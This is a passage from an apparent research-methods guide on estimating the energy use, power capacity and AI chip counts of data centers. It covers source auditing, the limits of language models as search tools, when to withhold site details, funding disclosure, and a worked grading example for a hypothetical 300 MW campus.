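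A recent citation can hide old data. Jha and colleagues' 2025 projection to 2030 took its figure for the water used to generate electricity from a 2016 report. That report relied on one from 2003, which used data from 1995–2000.

Masanet found that 39% of the studies were easy to replicate and another 29% could be replicated with more effort. The audit calls the total "roughly four-fifths", but it is 68%, or about two-thirds. Readers can spot this error because Masanet published the scores for every study. Publishing the scoring rules too lets readers challenge the scores, which matters because one person assigned them all.

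Both audits covered energy or water for data centers in general. No one appears to have audited estimates of AI chips at individual sites.

### Language models as search tools

Language models can read many documents quickly, but they can also invent facts. When Pilz and colleagues used GPT-4o to build their catalog, they reduced this risk by giving the model the text of one page at a time. They also told it what to write when a page named no system or gave no chip count, because a model that has to produce a number is more likely to make one up.

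Even so, the instructions included a sample answer listing "50,000 NVIDIA H100s" at an unnamed Microsoft site in Arizona, and a model can copy an example like this into its real answers. At least two-thirds of the roughly 2,500 candidates from the automated search did not become separate entries in the dataset, so much work remains after the search. This fraction isn't an error rate, because many of those candidates were probably real systems that were too small or went by several names.

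Models can also merge facts about different sites. A model asked about "Colossus" might combine the chip count of Colossus 1 with the power of Colossus 2, and each number would look right on its own. Pilz and colleagues tried to catch this in their second round of searches by asking Perplexity whether several supercomputers had roughly the same name.

Newer models make fewer of these mistakes than GPT-4o did, but their answers are still only leads. A correct answer doesn't show a reader where the number came from or what it measures. The researcher has to open the original document, find the number, check its date and unit, and save a copy. If the document doesn't contain the number, the researcher should drop the claim. A second model's agreement isn't independent confirmation, because both models may be drawing on the same article.

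OHCHR asks investigators who use automated tools to record each tool's name, version and inputs. Pilz and colleagues nearly meet this standard because they named their tools and published both sets of instructions in full.

### When to withhold information

Pilz and colleagues decided not to publish how they found Chinese AI supercomputers, and they removed details from the paper that could identify the supercomputers. They explained that Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had been redacted or replaced with malware. Publishing the method could have destroyed the sources that they and others relied on.

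The drawback is that readers can't tell how thorough the Chinese search was, and a weak search would make China's share of the dataset too low. The team therefore invited other researchers to request the method. OHCHR accepts a similar compromise by advising investigators to keep confidential details of sources and methods separate from the material they must disclose in court. It also recommends saving any page that is likely to disappear, which here means saving it before publishing a report that cites it.

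Whether to publish exact locations is a harder question. The Federation of American Scientists published coordinates for data centers in several countries, and for the substation at one American campus, to a hundredth of an arcsecond, or about 30 centimeters on the ground. Readers can use them to find the same building in Google Earth and check whether the analyst identified it correctly. Withholding coordinates would often achieve little, since these buildings are huge, permits list many of their addresses, and Google publishes a directory of its own data centers.

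Someone planning sabotage would benefit from a list that puts a site's location, substation and backup generators in one place, even if each fact is already public. The risk can rise after publication, for example if a war breaks out nearby.

Publishing a site's address seems reasonable if the owner has announced the site, because the address helps residents and other researchers and adds little risk. There is less reason to publish a detailed map of the site's power connections, or the address of an unannounced site that a local source revealed. In these cases, a researcher can give the county and the size of the site, and let a trusted colleague check the rest.

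### Funding and other interests

ODNI tells analysts to describe a source's motives and possible bias, and the same applies to the people who make estimates. Firms that sell data on construction delays benefit if customers believe delays are common and hard to predict. Cisco sells the equipment that carries the traffic, and 30% of the energy publications used its traffic data.

The Federation's satellite study is a good example of disclosure. Its author reports the connection to Epoch AI's database and a fellowship from GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, that paid for the work. The funding isn't very worrying, because there is no sign that the study was written to please its funder. It disputes an argument by Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, and Heim listed GovAI as an affiliation in 2025.

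A figure can be correct even when its source has an interest in it. A reader who knows about that interest can look for confirmation from someone with different interests, such as a rival firm or a regulator.

### Grading a made-up 300 MW site

Suppose a cloud company has announced a "300 MW AI campus" with three identical halls in the United States. A researcher collects the following evidence in September 2026:

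| Claim | Evidence | Grade | How to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company plans 300 MW | Press release and nine news stories based on it | B2 | Report as the company's plan |
| The site may have 308 MW of backup power | Air permit for 112 generators of 2.75 MW | A2 | Report as permitted, not installed |
| Two halls are complete | Satellite image and county occupancy certificates | A1 | State as fact, with a date |
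| One hall is running | Warm cooling units on one thermal drone flight | B2 | Call it "very likely" |
| A certain AI developer rents the site | One article with an unnamed source | C3 | Label "speculative" or leave out |
| The site has 65,000 B200 chips | A language model's answer, with a link that doesn't give the number | F6 | Leave out |

The researcher then has to work out whether "300 MW" is total facility power or IT power. If it is total facility power, a peak PUE of 1.4 gives about 214 MW of IT power, of which two halls would have 143 MW. If it is IT power, two halls would have 200 MW.

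The cooling equipment at the two finished halls suggests about 140 MW of IT power (80% interval: 100–196 MW), which fits the first reading better. The generator permit also supports that reading, since its 308 MW would cover a campus with 300 MW of total power but not one with 420 MW. But large AI sites sometimes have less backup power than they need at peak, so the first reading merits "probably" rather than "almost certainly".

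No evidence identifies the chips. At 140 MW, the two halls could support about 101,000 H100e with H100s, 162,000 with B200s or 196,000 with Google's TPU v7s. The researcher can put these figures in a note as scenarios, and say that a delivery record or a company statement about the chips would settle the question. The note should also explain that the planned IT power depends on the reading of "300 MW" and the assumed PUE. The main text could then say:

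> By mid-September 2026, two of the three planned halls were complete and one was very likely running. The site had cooling for about 140 MW of IT power (80% interval: 100–196 MW), out of a planned total of probably about 214 MW.
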